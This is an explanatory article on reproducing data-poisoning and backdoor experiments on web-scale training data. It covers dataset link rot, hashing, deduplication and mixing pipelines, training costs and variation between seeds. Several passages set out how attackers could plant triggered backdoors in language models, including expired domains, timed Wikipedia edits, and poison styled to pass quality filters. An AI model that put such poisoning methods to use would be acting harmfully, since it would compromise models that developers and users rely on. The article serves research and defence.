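# Reproducing machine learning security experiments that train on web-scale data, and the proxy metrics used when retraining is too costly

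## What does it mean to reproduce a security experiment that trains on web data?

Machine learning security is the study of how attackers can make a trained model misbehave or reveal information, and what defenders can do about it. Developers train large models on web-scale datasets, which contain millions to billions of items that software gathers automatically from the web, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add something to the training data. Researchers test how serious this threat is by training models on data they have tampered with. Few teams can afford to repeat these experiments, so much of the evidence comes from cheaper substitute measurements.

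One prominent claim from this work is that about 250 planted documents can give a language model a hidden behaviour, and that larger models with larger training sets need no more than small ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, based it on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The affected models wrote normally until a particular phrase appeared in their input, and then produced gibberish. An outsider who wants to check this needs:

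- the data, meaning both the ordinary documents and the planted ones, and the order in which the model saw them;
- the training code, with its settings and software versions;
- enough computing power to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- the phrase that sets off the behaviour;
- the evaluation, meaning the test prompts, the number of outputs per prompt and the rule for deciding which outputs count as gibberish.

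The way an attack is evaluated affects its measured success rate. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the unwanted output. Making only one attempt per prompt would give a lower success rate for the same model. Details like this often do not fit in a paper's methods section, which is why the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommends that researchers also share their input data, their methods in executable form where possible, and a description of the hardware and software. In computer science, the code, data, models and instructions released with a paper are usually called its artifact.

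### The basic terms

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a large general dataset. Developers then turn the model into a useful assistant through post-training. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset.

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes between poisoning that degrades a model overall, poisoning that affects a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as the phrase in the gibberish experiment. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger.

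The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacked model does what the attacker wanted. A model might produce the unwanted output for reasons other than the attack, so careful experiments also test a clean model, trained without poisoned data, and run the poisoned model on inputs without the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the clean models never produced the attacker's output, and the poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger.

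The poison count is the number of poisoned items in the training set, and the poison rate is the share of the training set they make up, measured in items or tokens. If an attacker plants 250 documents in a training set of one million, the count is 250 and the rate is 0.025%. Doubling the training set with clean documents halves the rate to 0.0125% but leaves the count unchanged. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues claim that the count decides the outcome. If the rate did, an attacker would need more than twenty times as many documents against the largest model as against the smaller one.

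### Four ways to get the result again

The National Academies distinguish reproduction from replication. Reproduction tests whether others can check a published result and whether the data and analysis support it, using the original data, code and conditions. Replication tests whether researchers can find the result again by redoing the study with newly gathered data, and often with different methods. Whether the result holds in a broader set of circumstances is a separate question. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, adopted nearly the reverse usage of the two terms in 2016 and harmonised its terms only in 2020. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues applied the National Academies' definitions to machine learning security in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*.

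The strictest kind of reproduction is bitwise, where every parameter of the second trained model matches the first to the last digit. Training involves random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed, so different seeds give different models. Using the same seed is not enough, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, if a machine that keeps four significant digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,001. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different types of processor split them differently.

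Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish deterministic computations, which give the same result each time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducible ones, which also give that result on different hardware. Even leading developers can achieve determinism. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system behind DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. Bitwise reproducibility across hardware is harder. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, achieved it by fixing the order of every sum, and used the method to train a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They published the data and a saved copy of the model for every 100 steps, so that an outsider can replay any single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they propose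 that many volunteers each check a few steps. Training ran at about a fifth of the speed of an optimised conventional run.

For the 250-document claim, a bitwise match would show that the published models came from the declared data and recipe, with 250 planted documents and nothing undisclosed. That would be a strong guarantee against fraud and mix-ups, but it would not show that the recipe was sound. As the National Academies point out, an undetected error in the code will produce the same wrong result a second time. A bug in the script that scores gibberish would be one such error.

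Most machine learning researchers settle for reproduction within a tolerance, where the second result has to fall inside an accepted range around the first. Choosing that range is awkward for backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model call an outside program. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that threshold, whether a run succeeded depended on the random seed. Two teams with identical data and code but different seeds could therefore end up with one backdoored model and one normal model, without either making a mistake. A single rerun in that region is very weak evidence, so it is better to compare the share of seeds that succeed. For the opening claim, agreement within a tolerance would show that the result did not depend on one seed or one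 machine, but only for that dataset and those planted documents.

A replication would start from a fresh collection of web text, newly written poison and, ideally, independent code. Success would be evidence that the effect does not depend on a quirk of the original data. The National Academies warn against relying on any one attempt, since a single replication can neither guarantee that the original result was right nor refute it. A team can also replicate a web-data experiment by accident, if it downloads what it thinks is the same dataset after the underlying pages have changed.

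Generalisation is the question of whether the result holds in other settings. The opening claim has two parts, that the count of poisoned examples matters rather than their rate in the training data, and that the count needed is about 250. *SilentCall* supports the first part in a new setting, since a larger clean dataset gave no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, but the number needed was several times higher. Hu and colleagues tested a more demanding behaviour, making a software agent run an attacker's command, and required it to survive post-training. In a single run with one seed, their largest model trained on 2,500 planted documents, ten times the 250 figure, and ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so count and rate changed together and their effects cannot be separated. At most,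 I think these results show that the figure of 250 is specific to the gibberish backdoor, while the idea that count matters more than rate has somewhat wider support.

### Why security makes this harder

Security claims are often about the worst case. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write this down for attacks on the inputs of a finished model f. Let C(x) be the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use in place of x, and let d measure how far apart two outputs are. The quantity of interest is

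δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), taken over all x′ in C(x).

Nobody can compute this maximum for a large model. An attack tries one particular x′, so the damage it does is only a lower bound on δ*. The same is true of poisoning, with sets of planted documents in place of altered inputs. In both cases, a failed attack is almost no evidence that the model is safe, because a better attack may exist.

An attack's success can depend heavily on how the planted documents are written. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing them, with the same share of poison and the same model size. One gave an attack success rate of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. A team that had tried only the weaker version might have concluded that the model was fairly safe. Likewise, when Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents did not produce their backdoor, the result applied only to documents of the kind they tested. And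 if a replication of the 250-document result failed, the reason might be that the replicators wrote less effective poison.

Claims about defences have the opposite problem, because a defence looks good when attacks on it fail, and exactly reproducing a weak test will give the same good result. This has often happened with defences against attacks on model inputs. Schwinn and colleagues note that later evaluations showed most of the proposed heuristic defences to be flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published. NIST cites one group that got around 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. A new and stronger attack is therefore usually more useful for testing a defence than a faithful rerun.

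Cost is also a greater obstacle here. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a rigorous backdoor experiment traditionally requires training from scratch both with and without the poisoned data, which is infeasible for leading models because a single run can cost millions of dollars.

Finally, some researchers withhold their artifacts on purpose. Misuse was the most commonly cited potential harm in the papers that *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveyed, and a released attack kit or backdoored model could help attackers. Souly and colleagues withheld code and data that might make such attacks easier, but argued that publishing the finding would help defenders more than attackers. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), on backdoors in image models, came with code but no backdoored models, and Hu and colleagues released their code. Caution doesn't explain all withholding,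 though. In a survey of research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found that half the papers withheld their source code and only 7% described this as a security measure.

Without the original code and poisoned data, people outside the team can only replicate the 250-document result, not reproduce it in the strict sense. Withholding a backdoored model also prevents them from rerunning the evaluation with the model and its trigger, a partial check that requires no training.

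### Proxy metrics

A full run is the full-scale training run that a claim is about. A proxy metric is a measurement that needs fewer resources, which researchers use in place of the outcome of one or more full runs. A useful way to sort proxies is by the training they let researchers skip.

Some proxy metrics avoid repeated training runs, and the clearest case is in privacy research. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. The thorough way to evaluate such an attack is to train the model many times, with and without the record, and compare the results. Rando and colleagues call this impractical for large generative models, so researchers have a strong incentive to use a single model to estimate how much leaks. In poisoning research, a graded score of how far a model has moved towards the attacker's goal may similarly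 give more information from one run than a count of successes would.

Researchers also often avoid full-scale runs by using a proxy model, a smaller or less trained model that stands in for the full-scale one. For their follow-up experiments, Souly and colleagues took a published, half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pretraining for a few hundred steps on various mixtures of clean and poisoned data.

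The proxies that need the least compute require no training on poisoned data. For example, a researcher can estimate how much poisoned data an attacker could get into a dataset. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its some 400 million captioned images. This estimate measures the attacker's opportunity, but not whether a model trained on those images would learn anything from them.

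A proxy can support a claim without reproducing the experiment behind it. In the continued-pretraining runs, attack success again tracked the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which is evidence for the general claim even though nobody repeated a full run. The strength of that evidence depends on the proxy's validity, which is how well it supports the particular conclusion drawn from it. The poison rates in those runs were at least 0.1%, hundreds of times higher than in the 13-billion-parameter model, so extending the result to that model needs a separate argument.

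Using a small model to reproduce a result about a larger one is sometimes circular. Suppose a team shows that 250 documents are enough to backdoor a small model, and offers this as evidence about a model a hundred times larger. This inference assumes that the required number does not grow with model size, which is the original claim.

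## Why is it hard to assemble the same training set twice?

Repeating a web-scale experiment requires the same training data, and the dataset's name is often not enough to get it. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, collects the material. The publisher then releases either the copies or a list of links to the originals. Other teams download the data, filter it, remove duplicates, mix sources in chosen proportions, split the text into tokens and order it for training. Two careful teams can end up with different data at each step, and some of the differences could determine whether an attack works.

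### Lists of addresses and stored snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) divides web-scale datasets by what the publisher releases. Some publishers release stored snapshots, such as Common Crawl's regular copies of a large part of the web and Wikipedia's dumps of all its articles. Others release only a list of addresses with a label or caption for each, because storing the content would cost too much or raise privacy or copyright problems. For example, LAION-5B, from the nonprofit LAION, lists more than five billion image addresses with captions. The images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes.

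Teams that train on a snapshot get the same files as long as they choose the same snapshot. The developers of BERT, an influential early language model, advised people who wanted to reproduce their results to download the latest Wikipedia dump, but English Wikipedia makes two dumps a month. Wikipedia's software copies the articles one after another over most of a day, so a malicious edit that is live for only a few minutes can enter the dump if the software copies the article during that time. Editors may soon remove the edit from the website, which keeps it out of the next dump but not the one already made. A team that trained on the next dump could then honestly report that it had failed to reproduce the poisoning.

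When a dataset is distributed as a list of addresses, each team downloads the content itself, later than the publisher did, and some of it is gone. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports about 1.12 billion valid addresses among the 1.39 billion in the dataset DataComp-1B, so nearly a fifth no longer worked. Content can also disappear before a dataset is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and Carlini and colleagues found that some of its images were already on expired domain names on the day of its release. Expired names are also a security problem because anyone can register one and serve a different image from the old address.

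Teams also handle failed downloads differently. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that needed exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, another dataset that consists only of addresses. Whenever a download failed permanently, the software drew a new address from the 1.7 million left over. A second team using the same method would also report 100,000 images, but they would not be the same images, because different links would have stopped working by then.

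Link loss affects privacy research too. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) tests whether an attacker can tell which images were in the training set of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-5B. About 10% of the links were dead, and a live link might no longer lead to the image used in training, so some of the supposed training images may never have been in the training set. The paper argues that this only makes the attack look weaker than it is. If 5% of the supposed training images were wrong, even a perfect attack could recognise only 95% of them. That seems right for mislabelled images, but the test also leaves out every image that has disappeared, and those may have been easier or harder to recognise than those that remain.

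### How much of LAION-400M changed?

Dead links are easy to count. It is much harder to tell how many live links now lead to something else. Carlini and colleagues tried to measure this for LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B, by comparing their own downloads from April and August 2022 with the original release of November 2021. Nobody had saved the original image files, but the original CLIP embeddings still existed. CLIP is a model that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), so that images with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b measures how closely their directions agree:

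cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues counted an image as modified if the similarity between its old and new vectors was below 0.99, meaning they were more than about 8 degrees apart. By this measure, 175 million of the dataset's 408 million images (43%) had changed by April, and 183 million (45%) had changed by August.

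Websites often re-encode photographs to save space, or resize or crop them. This changes the pixels and so moves the vector slightly, although a person would see the same picture. A threshold so close to 1 catches many of these harmless changes, so we can't conclude that almost half the pictures had been swapped for other pictures.

The timing also suggests that many of the images counted as changed had not been replaced by websites. The count reached 175 million in the first five months and rose by only 8 million in the next four. If websites had been replacing pictures at a steady rate, the August figure would have been far higher. Much of the total probably reflects a one-off difference, for instance in size or compression, between the files LAION used to compute its vectors and the files Carlini and colleagues downloaded. Nobody can check this without the original files.

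Carlini and colleagues had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), which they had downloaded in 2018. Of the dataset's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. This is a strict test, since a single altered byte counts as a change.

The team made these comparisons to look for attackers, who would show up as domains with both changed images and a new owner. In CC3M, they found one such domain by comparing visual similarity, and a speculator was using it to serve advertisements. Comparing exact bytes flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had re-encoded the images. In LAION-400M, the team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing that looked malicious.

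Even harmless drift can affect an attack experiment. In a test on a local copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues chose ten labels and, for each one, replaced 1,000 images whose captions fit the label with a single unrelated picture. After training, the model mislabeled six of the ten pictures. If a fifth of the clean images disappeared before someone repeated this test, the planted images would remain, because the experimenters insert them by hand, so their share of the data would rise by a quarter. If the attack's success depends on the number of planted images, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the loss should make little difference. If it depends on their share, the rerun will make the attack look stronger than it was.

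### Checking files with hashes

A publisher can protect a list of addresses by adding a hash of each file. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Someone who downloads the dataset can recompute each hash and discard any file that does not match.

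The check also discards images with harmless changes, such as resizing. A team that downloaded CC3M in 2023 and applied this check would have kept 1.1 million images, a third of the original dataset. A perceptual hash gives similar fingerprints to images that look alike, so a resized photograph still passes. But it is not secure, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

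After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the datasets they had studied added SHA-256 hashes. Adoption elsewhere was patchy:

| Dataset | Protection of image contents |
|---|---|
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256 hashes, added after the warning |
| PubFig and FaceScrub (older datasets of faces) | Cryptographic hashes, which most download scripts ignore |
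| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes |
| MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC (all 2023) | None when Carlini and colleagues checked |

Users may ignore hashes even when a dataset publishes them. LAION made its hashes optional, and Carlini and colleagues say that many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Two teams that both enforce the hashes can be sure that any image they both have is identical, but they cannot recover a missing file from its hash. Nobody saved the original LAION-400M images, so that dataset's hashes can only verify that an image matches a later copy.

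Storing the content is more reliable than storing links to it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that nobody can fully reproduce LAION-5B from its links, and recommends openly licensed images, which a publisher may store and distribute. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes such a collection. If an image must be removed, the maintainers replace it with a similar one from about 25 million spares. This keeps the dataset's size and general character stable, but an exact reproduction still needs the old version.

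### Withdrawn, blocked and undisclosed data

Publishers sometimes have to withdraw a dataset because it contains material they never meant to include. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* revealed that LAION-5B included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. According to LAION (2024), the investigation identified 1,008 suspect links. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect material.

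The reissue, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. To find illegal images without opening them, LAION compared hashes of its own images with hashes of known abuse images supplied by child protection organisations. It had computed its own hashes in 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' warning about poisoning. LAION found 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch (2024) had reported in its investigation of personal photographs of children. These photographs were not illegal, and LAION could confirm private information in only some of them.

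The reissue differs from the original by far more than these few thousand links. LAION also removed every item that had both a very high score for unsafe content and suspicious keywords, about 65 million pairs. A second, stricter version leaves out about 176 million, including most sexual content. Removing so many harmless items also serves to keep anyone from identifying the illegal links by comparing the old and new lists. LAION reports 5.5 billion pairs in Re-LAION-5B, compared with the more than 5.85 billion it reported for its datasets in an earlier notice, and the removals explain only part of that difference.

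Losing a few per cent of the images may not matter much for most experiments, but the removed images are not a random sample. One of Carlini and colleagues' attacks was meant to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures, which it paired with captions that the LAION-400M index marked as unsafe. The stricter version of Re-LAION omits most such material, so a team that tried the attack there would have far fewer places to insert the poisoned images. A different result might then be due to the cleaning of the dataset rather than the strength of the attack.

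Text datasets have had similar trouble, mostly over copyright. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1* that copyright complaints led to takedowns of the Pile, an earlier public text corpus. They also describe a sharp rise, starting in mid-2023, in the number of websites that block AI crawlers. *Public Domain 12M* cites an estimate that up to 45% of previously accessible content in major datasets became restricted between August 2023 and January 2024. A team that respects these restrictions when gathering new web text for a replication will therefore get a different selection of websites. An attacker has no reason to block crawlers, so the same planted pages would make up a larger share of what remains.

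Many developers do not disclose their training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 language model releases. Of the 27 that provided the model's parameters but little of the material behind it, 23 stated the size of the dataset, and none gave enough information for outsiders to replicate the data. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the proportion of each, but later reports gave only broader descriptions. Outsiders can still test attacks on the finished models, but they cannot train a clean or poisoned version on the same data.

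### From raw pages to training data

Two teams that start with the same raw web pages still have to turn them into training data, and each choice they make is effectively an experimental variable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process unusually fully for the Olmo 3 language models and their pretraining dataset, Dolma 3. Both come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute.

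They started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots and used a program to extract the readable text from each page. Another extraction program might keep text that theirs dropped, such as comments, menus or hidden passages, where an attacker could plant poison. Filters then removed pages from blocked websites, very short or very long documents, text with too many symbols or too much repetition, spam and anything not in English. This cut the number of documents by 84.6%, from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion. Filters like these may well remove poisoned documents that contain long runs of gibberish, so an experimenter who adds the poison after filtering is assuming that it would have got through.

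Removing duplicates had a similarly large effect, and took three steps:

1. Exact matching removed identical copies, which left 12.8 billion documents.
2. Near-duplicate matching grouped documents that differed only slightly and kept the most recently crawled one from each group, which left 9.8 billion.
3. Substring matching looked for passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words) that occurred more than once, and removed most of the repeats. This cut the remaining text by 14%.

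If an attacker posts the same document on 250 websites, the first step reduces the poison count from 250 to one. Small variations between the copies would get them past the first step but probably not the second. Because the pipeline keeps the latest version, an attacker could also replace a genuine page in the training set by publishing a poisoned copy of it later. A team that kept the oldest version would keep the original instead. Chance also affects which copies remain, because Ettinger and colleagues ran the near-duplicate step separately on 32 parts of the data, and near-copies in different parts could both survive.

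Researchers must choose what counts as a duplicate. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared captions in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and found that 54% of entries were duplicates. When it compared web addresses instead, duplication in the datasets it examined was roughly ten times lower. Two teams that both report removing duplicates could therefore train on datasets of very different sizes. The choice matters for privacy as well as poisoning, since earlier experiments cited by Islam and Zaman show that removing duplicates reduces how much text a model memorises.

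Mixing determines how often each of the remaining documents appears in training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, as scored by a small classifier. They trained many small models on different mixtures to choose each topic's share, and repeated the best text up to seven times. In one of their examples, the top 5% of documents appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. With those settings, 250 poisoned documents could appear a total of 1,750 times or not at all, depending on their quality scores. The classifier's training examples of good text included chatbot conversations and simple explanations of difficult questions, so an attacker might raise the score by imitating that style.

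The size of the final mixture also affects how many poisoned documents reach training. After deduplication, the pool held 9.67 billion web documents, of which 3.15 billion entered the full training mixture. If selection were random, about 81 of 250 poisoned documents in the pool would enter that mixture. Only about two would enter the smaller mixture of 84.5 million web documents that Ai2 offers for cheaper experiments. Anyone claiming that 250 documents are enough therefore needs to specify where they were counted. Souly and colleagues' result is about documents in the training set, while an attacker has to count documents published on the web.

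Tokenisation and ordering come last. A different tokeniser may split a trigger phrase into different pieces. Software also packs documents into fixed-length sequences, and may cut a planted document between the trigger and the behaviour that should follow it. Order can matter because poison near the start of training is followed by more clean data, which might weaken its effect. Using the same seed does not guarantee the same order, because the result of the shuffle also depends on the list of files.

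*Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) shows how much a team has to publish to pin these choices down. It lists the source repositories, their settings and sampling weights, the tokeniser, the marking of document boundaries and the seed. The sources contain 42.1 billion unique tokens, but training used 144.2 billion, so the model saw each token more than three times on average. The paper presents this list as enough to rebuild the corpus byte for byte, but that is true only while the source repositories keep the same files online.

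### What open datasets fix

Since 2025, several groups have released language models with everything needed to rebuild the training data. All 14 open-source releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met its standard for replicable data, partly because of how they defined the category. Ai2 published Olmo 3 with its cleaned pool of about 9 trillion tokens, the training mixture, the code for each processing step and copies of the model saved throughout training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announced a similar release of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, small enough for groups with modest computing resources to train. Releases like these avoid link loss, so two teams can start from the same text.

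Published training sets do not always provide an exact record of the training run. Ettinger and colleagues describe their published mixtures as reconstructions of the data that the models sampled during training. The mixtures include every token the model saw but do not record the order. *SwaFlow* (2026), a set of small language models for studying training, also publishes the order, as a separate dataset. The release includes the seed, the mixture weights, the file layout and a checksum for each input file. With a batch of B sequences, step t of training always reads positions tB to (t+1)B − 1, and a tool can trace any step back to its source documents. The developers checked 170 sequences from eight points in training, and all of them matched the source text exactly. With this record, another team could repeat a poisoning experiment with each planted document at the same point in training.

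Open data can still disappear for legal reasons. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the licence on a collection such as Dolma does not cover the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. They tried to avoid this problem in their own dataset, the Common Pile, by using only public domain and openly licensed text. The dataset contains about eight terabytes from 30 sources, and they released it with the exact mixture they used to train two 7-billion-parameter models. They warn, however, that some documents may carry false licences and that owners can change their terms later.

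This legal safety also makes the Common Pile somewhat less realistic. Its general web text comes only from pages with a Creative Commons notice, and Kandpal and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, so an attacker would find it harder to get a page into this dataset than into an ordinary web crawl. A result about how a model responds to 250 poisoned documents might still apply to other datasets, but a result about how easily an attacker can insert those documents probably would not.

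Open data also does not remove the differences between types of hardware. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports these differences even for retraining on its own public corpus with recorded settings.

Finally, open datasets encourage unrealistic poisoning tests, because it is easiest to add the poison to the finished mixture, after filtering. A more realistic test would add it to the raw pages, but few teams can process 252.6 billion documents. Filters for length, symbols, repetition and language work on each document separately, so a team can get much of the benefit by running only its poisoned documents through the published filters, removing duplicates among them, and reporting how many survive alongside the attack success rate.

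## What does it cost to repeat the training, and how many runs are needed?

A team with the right data still needs enough computing power to train on it more than once, because the same training procedure produces a different model each time. The price of one run therefore affects who can repeat an experiment and how conclusive the repetition can be.

### The cost of 72 models

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations C needed to train a language model with N parameters on D tokens:

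C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the model uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. This rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating tokens to one another. For Donaghy and colleagues' model of 1.6 billion parameters, the rule gives 9.7 billion operations per token, while the training speeds they measured imply about 11.2 billion, so the rule is good enough for a rough budget.

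Souly and colleagues trained their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained the two smaller sizes on half that ratio, the same ratio and double it, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, using three seeds for each number, which made 72 models. Training one 13-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10²² operations (6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens).

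An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training runs at 40% of that peak (its utilisation), the chip completes about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour.

| Model size | Tokens per run | Runs | Operations, all runs | H100-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 27 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 900 | 0.5% |
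| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 27 | 1.5 × 10²² | 10,500 | 6% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 9 | 5.3 × 10²² | 37,000 | 21% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 9 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 127,000 | 72% |
| All | | 72 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 175,000 | 100% |

The nine largest runs account for almost three quarters of the total. Doubling both the model's size and its training data quadruples the compute, so a 13-billion-parameter run takes about 470 times as much compute as a 600-million-parameter run with the same number of tokens per parameter.

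EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At those rates, training the 72 models would cost roughly $480,000 to $620,000. This estimate is based on the published model sizes and token counts, since Souly and colleagues did not report a cost. It could soon be out of date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a 40% rise in H100 rental prices by early 2026, as AI companies competed for chips.

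The estimated cost depends more on the assumed utilisation than on the assumed price. Donaghy and colleagues measured 40.5% utilisation with ordinary training software on one machine with eight H100s, but only 26.6% on six machines, where the chips spent more time exchanging results over a slow network. At 26.6%, the 72 models would take 263,000 hours and cost $720,000 to $930,000. With the bitwise reproducible software, utilisation on six machines was 5.1%, which would raise the cost to between $3.8 million and $4.8 million. These utilisation figures come from one fairly small model, so they are only a rough guide for the larger ones.

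These estimates exclude failed runs, storage, evaluation and staff. They also exclude clean models, because Souly and colleagues trained all 72 models on data that included planted documents and compared each model's output with and without the trigger. Adding three clean models for each of the eight combinations would raise the cost by a third.

### Why the same recipe gives different models

The seed determines the random starting values of a model's parameters and the order of its training data, but the same seed may produce different results on another system. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip generate three different sequences of random numbers from one seed. With conventional data-loading software, changing the number of chips also changes which documents the model processes together. A team that reuses the published seed on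 a smaller cluster may therefore train on the data in a different order without realising it.

Rounding causes further differences, even between two runs on the same machine with the same seed, because some software sums the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, which changes the rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes this problem in the step that computes parameter updates. Chips also round differently when calculating a × b + c, some only at the end and others after both the multiplication and the addition.

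These differences affect only the last digits of a number, but they can grow over a long training run because each step depends on the one before. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures how initialisation and data order separately affect the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, in a model of 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Either source alone seems enough to produce most of the variation, although each figure comes from only five models and could easily be off by a third.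 This suggests that recovering the exact data order when repeating a poisoning experiment would remove only a little of the variation between runs.

### How much do runs differ?

The standard way to measure variation between seeds is to train several models with the same settings and take the standard deviation of their final scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) first averages each model's score over its last few saved copies to smooth out short-term fluctuations. It notes that the measurement is too expensive at large scale, so most evidence comes from small models.

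The broadest public evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They trained nine new versions, each with a different seed, of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size. By the 6ND rule, the 45 new runs together needed about half as much compute as training one of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models.

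Most runs of the same size reached similar average scores and went through similar phases of learning. But at 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs had sudden jumps in loss during training and finished with unusually low accuracy. If van der Wal and colleagues had trained only three of those ten seeds, chosen at random, they would have had a 47% chance of missing both failures. Stopping bad runs early would have saved little compute. The internal statistics of the two runs looked unusual long before their scores dropped, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

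Models trained with different seeds can also have similar average scores but answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds was about 0.5, which means that two models chose the same answer to about five in eight questions with four options. This matters for security because an attack usually targets one specific behaviour, which may vary between seeds as individual answers do, even when average scores are similar.

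In later work, too, some results held across seeds and others varied. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the same runs to study which kinds of training data matter at different stages. The broad pattern held across normal seeds, but one of the two failed runs behaved quite differently. The study left out another seed because the public release lacked the record of its training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The effect of the seed depended on what was measured. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed, while one benchmark and the models' average ability to predict text were relatively stable.

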